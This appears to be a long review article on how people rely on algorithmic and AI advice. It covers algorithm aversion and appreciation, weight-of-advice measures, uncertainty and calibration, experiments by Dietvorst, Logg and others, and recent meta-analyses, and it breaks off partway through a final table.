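# Algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance: does telling people how uncertain a model is help them use its advice?

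## Advice from algorithms and the two ways of misusing it

Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation from a formula, statistical model or AI system that a person may accept, adjust or ignore before deciding. Psychologists first studied whether formulas predict better than experts, and later why people so often prefer the expert anyway. Engineers who study automation, and more recently computer scientists, worried instead that people accept machine errors they could have caught. Researchers who study appropriate reliance address both concerns. They ask whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as far as their information allows, and what designers could show them to help. One option is to show how uncertain the advice is.

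An admissions officer wants to admit the applicants who will do best, so she has to forecast how each one will perform. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, describes two ways to do this. She can read the application and form a judgement, or she can use the records of past students to build a model that combines the facts in the application into a single prediction. Suppose she does both, and she expects an applicant to finish near the top of the class while the model places him in the middle. She may have noticed something in his essay that the model can't use, or she may be giving a good essay too much weight. She can't tell which from the model's prediction alone.

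This literature uses "algorithm" broadly. Dietvorst and colleagues apply it to any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, including very simple ones. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which prisoners in Illinois would break the law again after parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A regression formula refines this method by weighting each factor to fit past cases. Recht places machine learning in the same family because it also turns rates of past occurrence into predictions.

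Large language models answer questions in ordinary prose. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the models' output can be partly correct, and that people consult them on life choices and ethical questions that have no clear benchmark. Results about one-number forecasts may not carry over to such advice.

### Formulas against experts

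If formulas predicted badly, nobody would need to explain why people reject them. The psychologist Paul Meehl showed in 1954, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, that they predict rather well. He gathered the studies, about 20 at the time, that had compared experts with a statistical rule. In every one the rule did as well as the experts or better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

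In some of these comparisons, people seem to have had an unfair advantage over the formula. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students. An equation predicted the same grades from two facts, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes, an eight-page form with questions on topics from siblings to hobbies, and an interview of their own. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for female students and less accurate for male students. In another study, psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale each predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 85% of the 139 patients who did not improve, and the staff identified 49%.

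Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled research on human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl break down the 136 studies behind that figure: 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the expert. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was comparable to that between getting 50% and 60% of cases right. The average therefore includes many ties, but the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and less in none. Grove and Meehl would also count the ties in the formula's favour, since it usually costs less.

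Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even a crude formula that gives every predictor equal weight beats intuition. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that combining data mechanically predicts performance at work and in college substantially better than holistic judgement, which practitioners still prefer.

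Why should counting win so regularly? Recht's answer is that the method of scoring nearly guarantees it. Take all the people whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the fraction of them for whom the outcome occurs. A forecaster who sees only those data must give them all the same probability, p. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance between p and what happened (1 or 0), a measure called the Brier score, the average penalty for the group is

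q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. The best forecast is therefore the group's rate, which a table of past rates estimates well as long as the future resembles the past. Recht argues that agreeing to judge forecasters by their averages builds in an advantage for statistics.

This leaves room for expert judgment. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the table. Meehl accepted this, and added that someone should count how often people are right when they say they have spotted an exception. Recht adds that the result holds only for questions with a small set of possible answers and for data that a machine can read, and that a rule loses accuracy as the population changes unless someone updates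 it. A sensible user of a formula would follow it most of the time and overrule it occasionally, but it is difficult to decide when to overrule it.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of failure

Asking people how much they trust a formula reveals little about how they use it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Lee and See draw this distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004), where they define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate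 Reliance*. In their review of experiments on AI advice, they warn that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately, so a display that raises trust scores may not improve anyone's decisions.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Engineers call the first error misuse and the second disuse. Researchers who study advice usually call them overreliance, which means following wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting right advice.

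Reducing one kind of misuse can easily increase the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so about two in three overrides rejected a right answer. Telling participants to override less would have preserved some of those right answers, but it would also have let through some of the errors they were catching.

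### Judge, see the advice, judge again

To measure reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. In the standard design, the judge-adviser system, people therefore answer each question twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gave 30 students 15 questions about the dates of historical events. After answering them all, the students saw each question again with their earlier answer and an estimate that the computer had drawn at random from those of 50 other people, and gave a final answer. Accurate final answers earned a bonus, and the students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment.

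The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

One of Yaniv's questions asked when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, sees the advice 1830, and settles on 1875. The student has moved 30 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives 1. Splitting the difference gives 0.5 and an answer of 1867 or 1868, very close to the correct year, 1869. That closeness is luck, but when two people err independently, their errors partly cancel, so someone with no reason to think the adviser better or worse should move about halfway. Yaniv's students moved much less, with a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv suggests that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's.

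Those advisers were human, so people who give a model's forecast little weight may only be discounting it as they would any advice. Algorithm aversion is more specific. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term for choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm, and researchers now also use it for giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Testing for the latter requires comparing the two kinds of adviser, which is easy to set up because the adviser in these experiments can be a person, a group or an algorithm, as *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, the weight of advice was only slightly lower for a personal AI assistant (0.41) than for a human expert (0.44).

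When the advice is very close to the first estimate, the denominator of the weight of advice approaches zero and the ratio becomes meaningless, so the same experiment dropped cases where the advice and the estimate differed by less than five units. It also forced every ratio to lie between 0 and 1, and so counted a person who moved away from the advice as having ignored it. Many decisions do not involve a number, and for those the researcher can look at who switches their answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then did both again. Both measures show how much people rely on advice, but judging whether they were right to do so takes further measures, because a weight of 0.8 can be excellent or a mistake depending on whether the advice was good.

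### Saying how uncertain a prediction is

The admissions officer's model produced one number for the applicant, but it could also have supplied a confidence score or an uncertainty interval. A *confidence score* is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, for instance "will graduate, 80%". An *uncertainty interval* is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, for instance "between the 40th and the 75th percentile of the class, with 90% probability". Many studies call this a confidence interval. People can produce intervals too. Yaniv asked his students for an earliest and a latest year, chosen so that the true date would fall between them with a probability of 0.95.

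Such statements are useful only if they match what happens. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If the model gives 200 applicants an 80% chance of graduating and 160 of them graduate, it is calibrated at that level; if only 120 do, it is overconfident. (Lee and See use the same word to mean a match between a person's trust and a machine's abilities.) A model that gave every applicant the college's overall graduation rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

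The formula for the average penalty also separates two sources of uncertainty. The term q(1 − q) remains even when the forecaster knows the group's rate exactly. If 70% of applicants with identical files graduate, 70% is the best forecast anyone can make from the files, because they don't show who will fall ill or leave for a job. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variability in the outcome itself. The term (p − q)² comes from getting the rate wrong. A model whose training data includes only three applicants from a foreign school system can't estimate their graduation rate reliably, but more records would help. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

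The border between the two depends on what the file contains. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected that a delinquent from a group in which 80% reoffend does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he is certain either to reoffend or not to, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Allport was in effect treating all uncertainty as epistemic. If the officer has relevant information that the model lacks, the model's uncertainty is a reason to use her own knowledge. If the outcome is equally unpredictable for everyone, her guess is no better than the model's.

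Researchers have therefore tested the proposal that people will know when to follow a model if they are told how uncertain it is. Suppose the model is right about 80 applicants in 100 and the officer, working alone, is right about 76. The model's confidence scores divide the applicants into 50 for whom it is right 94% of the time and 50 for whom it is right 66% of the time. If the officer is equally good on both halves, she can follow the model on the first and her own judgement on the second, and get 85 right. Researchers call this complementary performance, because the officer and the model together do better than either would alone.

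The gain can disappear if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for her. If she is right on 92% of the first half and 60% of the second, her overall accuracy is still 76%, but the same policy now yields 77%, which is worse than following the model every time. She needs to know how her own accuracy compares with the model's on the doubtful cases, and a confidence score doesn't include that information. Language models add a further difficulty because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for them than for earlier predictive models.

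People may also react to the uncertainty without using it to decide which predictions to trust. An officer who learns that the model is uncertain about some cases might become warier of all its predictions, including those it makes with 94% accuracy. A reassuring display might instead lead her to accept more of its advice, regardless of how uncertain each prediction is. This can look like better judgment if the model is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations and a breakdown of the AI's advice by type of input together raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants had become no better at telling correct advice from flawed advice. The rate rose because they followed the AI more often and its advice was usually correct.

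## How seeing errors turns people away from algorithms

Formulas usually forecast as well as experts or better, yet many professionals don't use them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms when making clinical predictions (Vrieze and Grove, 2009). Scholars had long speculated about why. Some thought people wanted perfect forecasts, and others thought people found formulas dehumanising or assumed a formula could never learn.

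Most of this was based on anecdote, as Dietvorst and colleagues noted in their 2015 paper on algorithm aversion. They tested a narrower idea, that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes they would forgive in a person. Their example is a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably forgive the mistake and keep trusting her own judgement. If her GPS had suggested the detour, she might stop using the GPS.

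### Betting on a model or on a person

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real past applicants, including test scores, interview quality and parents' education, and predicted the applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. This measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. A statistical model predicted the same percentile from the same facts.

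Participants first gained some experience of the forecasters, and chance decided what kind:

- The *human* group made 15 forecasts and learned the true percentile after each one.
- The *model* group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true percentile.
- The *model-and-human* group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the truth beside each of their own.
- The *control* group skipped this stage.

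All participants were then given 10 new applicants. Before starting, they had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all 10, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

The other experiments varied this design. In one, 354 people chose between the model and a participant from the first experiment, so their own skill was not at stake. In another, all 206 participants saw both forecasters perform, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy. The remaining two, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used a different task, ranking US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers who departed from them in 2011. Here only one forecast counted, earning $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

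People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Even so, in all four experiments that varied experience, participants who had seen the model perform bet on it less often than those who had not. Most participants who had not seen it perform chose the model, whereas those who had seen it usually chose the human. Watching the human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters perform, 610 saw the model do better (83% by the paper's count), yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

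The size of the effect varied considerably. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model in the first MBA experiment. The correlation was 0.23 when the human forecaster was another participant, and only 0.12 to 0.15 in the two airline experiments, where the model's advantage was greatest. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis was limited to people who had seen the model outperform the human (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people. The effect held in that larger sample, including among those who had seen the model outperform the human.

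### What confidence explains

After making their choice, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Participants who had seen only their own performance rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four experiments, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it, but seeing the human perform reliably lowered confidence in the human only when that human was someone other than the participant.

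The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Here they asked whether seeing the model perform changed people's bets by changing their confidence. The path through confidence in the model was significant in all four experiments, and the path through confidence in the human in none. (Confidence in oneself could still matter for other reasons. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less.)

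Confidence only partly explains people's choices. People who had seen the model perform were on average about equally confident in the model and the human, which would suggest a roughly even split. But most people who rated the two equally bet on the human, as if the human were the default. Seeing the model perform also reduced the number who chose it by more than the fall in confidence could explain. The researchers suggest that a confidence rating means little before someone has seen the model perform, or that a five-point scale misses some of the dislike. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have rated the model lower to justify their choice.

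The simplest version of the idea that people reject a model because they hoped it would be perfect doesn't explain the result either. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right, and the participants got 2. Participants who had seen the model perform expected only about 15 from it, which was still far too high. Yet every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. Among participants who believed this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

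### Gambling on a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, revived the idea of perfection in a subtler form, proposing that people feel each additional unit of error less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. Someone who feels this way will accept a larger average error for a better chance of a near-perfect forecast.

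This can lead a person to reject the better forecaster. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) models the penalty a person feels as the error raised to a power α. If α is 1, the penalty grows in proportion to the error. If α is ½, the penalty is the square root of the error, so missing by 16 feels only four times as bad as missing by 1. Suppose an admissions officer with α = ½ can use a model that always misses by 16 percentiles, or a colleague who is exactly right a quarter of the time and otherwise misses by 25. The model has the smaller average error (16 versus 18.75), but the officer would prefer the colleague, whose average penalty is lower (3.75 versus 4).

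- Average error: 16 for the model, and ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 25 = 18.75 for the colleague.
- Average penalty: √16 = 4 for the model, and ¼ × 0 + ¾ × √25 = 3.75 for the colleague.

The colleague's average error is 17% higher than the model's, and the officer still prefers him. Suppose that on a more predictable task the model always misses by 1, while the colleague is exactly right a quarter of the time and otherwise misses by 5. His average error is 3.75, which is 2.75 points higher than the model's, the same gap as before. But the penalties are now 1 for the model and about 1.7 for the colleague, so the officer chooses the model.

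Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. More people chose their own forecasts when outcomes were more random, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In another study, people paid more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to models with the same expected earnings but worse odds. These descriptions come from *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works. Even the best algorithm will rarely be nearly perfect when outcomes are partly random, and the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes the researchers' conclusion that better technology alone will not persuade people to use algorithms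 in such domains.

People also seem to forecast this way when there is no algorithm to reject. Dietvorst showed 250 people how many petals had spots on 35 five-petalled flowers and asked them to predict the number on the next flower. The mean was 3.2 and the median 4, but the most common number was 5, and 68% of participants predicted 5 or close to it. An officer with α = ½ would have said 4. Predicting 5 is best only for someone with α below about 2/9, so many participants may have cared even less about the size of a miss than the officer in the example. They probably weren't confused, because in two companion studies people who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common value. Participants weren't paid for accuracy in these studies, though, and might forecast differently if they were.

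The theory fits the 2015 results less well. Most of the people who rejected the airline model correctly thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right, so if they were gambling on a perfect answer, they should have chosen the model. Seeing errors shrank the model's perceived lead from about 14 perfect forecasts in 50 to 6 or 7, but did not reverse it. Dietvorst has a related explanation that fits these results better. In an experiment that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They seem to have considered whether the algorithm was good enough without considering whether they were.

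Under either explanation, stating a model's uncertainty could turn people away from it. A user who reads an honest statement that a forecast could easily miss by 20 points learns that a near-perfect answer is unlikely and that the model may fall short of her goal. She may then turn to her own judgement, although the same randomness limits her accuracy too.

### A bread shop with unpredictable customers

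In a 2024 conference paper, *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues found that people used an AI tool more when outcomes were noisier. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people reject algorithms in unpredictable domains. Participants ran a bread shop for 30 rounds. In each round, they entered the number of loaves they wanted to order before knowing the demand, saw the order an AI tool recommended, and chose between the two. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others, and nobody knew the range in advance.

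Participants followed the tool more often when demand was erratic (48.3% of rounds) than when it was steady (37.5%), but they trusted it less. At the end of the experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.82 with erratic demand and 4.82 with steady demand. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people facing erratic demand doubted themselves even more than they doubted the tool.

This is evidence against a simple rule that uncertainty drives people away, but it is not a clean test of the 2020 theory. Following the tool throughout would have raised profits by 27% with erratic demand and by only 3% with steady demand, so the group facing erratic demand had much more to gain. The tool also chose orders to maximise long-run profit rather than to forecast the next day's sales, so an order could be right without matching demand on any particular day.

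The trend over the 30 rounds looks more like the earlier findings. In the researchers' linear regression, the group with erratic demand began about 27 percentage points ahead in its use of the tool, but the lead shrank by 1.1 points per round and disappeared around the 25th. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the tool by how close it came to each day's demand and lost patience as the misses accumulated. The timing may also explain part of the gap between use and trust, because the figure for use is an average over all 30 rounds, while participants rated their trust after the last one.

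### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people dislike being stuck with an algorithm's mistakes, letting them adjust its forecasts slightly might help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants read that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for 20 students. Some had to leave the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. Others could change every forecast by a few percentiles, or overrule up to 10 of the 20. An earlier version of the paper also describes an experiment with the airline task. The table gives the share who chose the model.

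| Task and number of participants | No changes | Small changes to every forecast | Free changes to 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory (288) | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline ranks, online (1,040) | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, online (816) | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | – |

Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, although a change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5 on average. People who could change a forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by only about 5 on average.

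On the test-score task, participants who could change the model's forecasts were more accurate as a group, because more of them used the model. On the airline task, people who could change 10 forecasts however they liked chose the model as readily as those limited to small changes, but they altered its forecasts so much that they did no better than the group that could change nothing.

A further experiment tested whether the preference would survive seeing the model's errors. In it, 818 people made 10 forecasts with the model, learned how they had done, and chose a method for 10 more. Of those who had been able to adjust the first 10, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust them. Satisfaction with the method fell after the results came in only among people who had been unable to make changes, so seeing errors did not produce the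 usual loss of confidence here among those who could make them.

The remedy works by keeping people close to a good model. In the second set, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who left them alone missed by 18.2, a difference that could be chance. These figures give no sign that people could tell which forecasts needed correcting. People who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgement missed by 24.5. Participants had picked their own methods, though, so the more careful ones may have chosen to rely on the model.

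*Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, a later paper by other researchers, repeated the test on two online platforms. Its results partly confirm that control over the forecast reduces aversion, but they also raise concerns about reproducibility.

In the adjustment experiments, participants made their first choice after reading the model's average error but before seeing it make a mistake. Among those who could not adjust its forecasts, 32% and 47% chose the model on the test-score task, whereas in the 2015 experiments most people who knew nothing about the model's accuracy chose it. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differed, and every group in the later experiments was told the model's average error. Still, reading a single sentence about average error may put some people off a model, as watching it make errors does.

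### Track records, labels and the pooled evidence

A model's average error is hard to interpret for people who don't know their own. Altintas and colleagues therefore showed one group of bread sellers a running total of the profit the AI tool would have made, next to their own. This group's trust in the tool averaged 4.84, compared with 4.09 among people who saw only the recommendations. Use of the tool barely differed, at 48.2% of rounds with the running total and 45.2% without it. A running total may help because lucky and unlucky days cancel out, so users see the tool's long-run advantage as well as its latest miss. However, the researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

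Explaining the tool worked less well. Participants who read both why the tool made its recommendations and how it calculated them followed it in only 35.7% of rounds. Altintas and colleagues think these participants believed they could now do the calculation better themselves.

Another remedy is to tell people that an algorithm learns, since they have less reason to treat one mistake as a permanent defect if they expect it to improve. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments, with 1,167 participants and tasks from finance and healthcare, in which people made more use of an algorithm when it carried a "learning" label.

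*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion modestly, with an effect size of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people and algorithms interact reduced aversion more than changes aimed at the person or the algorithm. The abstract does not list uncertainty information among the interventions, so the average doesn't show how well a range or a confidence score would work.

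A meta-analysis of this kind also counts greater use of an algorithm as success, which makes sense only if the algorithm is accurate enough to justify that use. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, varied the algorithm's accuracy. They asked 288 people to forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a chart of the previous year's prices. Participants made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast, and then gave a final answer. The algorithm's average error was about 4.9% for half of the participants, which was better than people manage, and about 18.4% for the other half, which was worse. All participants knew their algorithm's average error.

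When participants had no practice and could set their final forecast freely, they relied on the two algorithms about equally. The accuracy figure seems to have meant little to people who didn't know their own accuracy. Practice reduced reliance on both algorithms, including the one that should have been given more weight than the participants' own forecasts. Some of the practice groups saw only their own results, so the cause may have been familiarity with the task as much as seeing an algorithm make errors.

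Experience can help people judge which algorithms to rely on. Tse and colleagues cite Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in which people screening X-rays of luggage relied more often on the algorithms that performed better. The share-price forecasters were less discerning. Despite the general worry about aversion, those with the good algorithm relied on it about as much as they should have, on average. But those with the bad one kept giving it weight even when their practice results implied that they were the better forecasters, and they would have done better to ignore it.

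## When people prefer algorithms

People who have not yet seen an algorithm make a mistake often give its advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named this tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. They suspected that earlier research had confused distrust of algorithms with overconfidence. A forecaster who keeps her own estimate instead of a model's may distrust models, or she may overrate her own judgment, in which case she would ignore a colleague too. Yaniv's students moved only about a quarter of the way towards advice from other people. To isolate attitudes to algorithms, a researcher has to give everyone the same advice and vary only whether it is labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person.

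Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute the same advice to either people or an algorithm, because it was usually an average of many people's answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

### The same number under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the estimate was the average guess of earlier participants, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. People moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm also gained more confidence.

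Two more experiments used tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In one, people saw how ten songs had done in the American pop charts and predicted each song's rank for the coming week. In the other, they read a description of a stranger, Julia or Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the stranger would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The table gives the mean weight of advice in these and two later experiments.

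| Task | Participants | "Algorithm" | "People" or "another person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate, with the source of the advice explained | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

People moved an extra 10 to 16% of the distance towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, although in most of these experiments they knew almost nothing about the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also showed the materials of the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, and offered them a bonus for predicting the result accurately. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but people gave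 the algorithm's advice more weight, by about the same amount.

Logg and colleagues also tested whether people would choose an algorithm when they could have a human adviser instead. They offered this choice to a further 52 people in the repeat of the weight experiment, and 39 chose the algorithm over another participant.

### Oneself as the rival

People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task from the 2015 aversion experiments. Before making an estimate or seeing any results, 403 participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people had more confidence in themselves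 than in a stranger. So part of what looks like aversion in such choices is confidence in one's own judgement.

Experience weakened the preference for algorithms further. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked on US national security with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated the man's weight and gave probabilities for three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament, and its label again varied. Members of the public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and when it was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts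 were less accurate than the public's.

This result depends on three events, though it is often used as a warning about experts, and the advice was poor on one of them. Logg and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, with 0 for a perfect forecast. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, which were imposed two days before the deadline after a forecast of only 12%. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% each time. It was reasonable to be reluctant to adopt such advice outright. The professionals still did worse than people who moved further towards it, which suggests that their own forecasts were no better. They also discounted human advice, so their behaviour shows a general reluctance to take advice more than a dislike of algorithms. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites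 research showing that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight.

### How both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the earlier ones. Their participants never learned how accurate the advice was, and most people in the 2015 experiments also chose the model until they saw it make errors. Whether people see a model's errors in practice depends on the decision. A driver learns within the hour whether her GPS was right, but an admissions officer never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done.

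Whether people seem to prefer algorithms also depends on how researchers measure reliance. Suppose the officer thinks a model's estimate deserves 40% of the weight and her own 60%. If she can adjust her estimate, she moves 40% of the way towards the model's, which is more than people usually move towards advice. If she must choose one of the two estimates, she chooses her own. Researchers would count her as receptive in the first case and averse in the second, although her opinion of the model is the same in both.

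The way a study measures preference may even reverse the apparent effect of feedback. Harvey and De Baets (2025) point out in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that people who forecast from a set of facts, like those about the MBA applicants, prefer algorithms before they see results and human judgement afterwards. Studies in which people extend a series of past values have found the opposite. But the first type of study asked people to choose between forecasts, while the second measured how far they adjusted their forecasts in response to advice.

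Another difference is how personal the decision is. When Logg's participants judged romantic attraction, which is subjective, they were predicting a stranger's feelings as a number between 1 and 100. People behave differently when the decision concerns their own tastes or bodies. Logg and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. They also cite work in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's. But the doctor was also an expert, whereas the human advisers in Logg's first experiments were ordinary participants.

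### What the pooled experiments show

Two large meta-analyses published in 2025 tried to work out which of these differences matter. Both express each result as Cohen's d, the gap between the average responses to AI and to a human, in standard deviations. A negative d means people favoured the human.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They predicted that people would prefer AI only where it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to require treating someone as an individual. In those settings the average effect was 0.27, and in all others it was −0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), an account from the business school of one of the researchers, gives stock forecasts as an example where both conditions hold. It contrasts them with skin cancer, where patients often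 prefer a human doctor even if an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that their case is unique.

The researchers also checked whether the result depended on where they drew the line between high and low capability, or between high and low need for personal treatment. Their supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports these averages when they divided the settings at the median on each:

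| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

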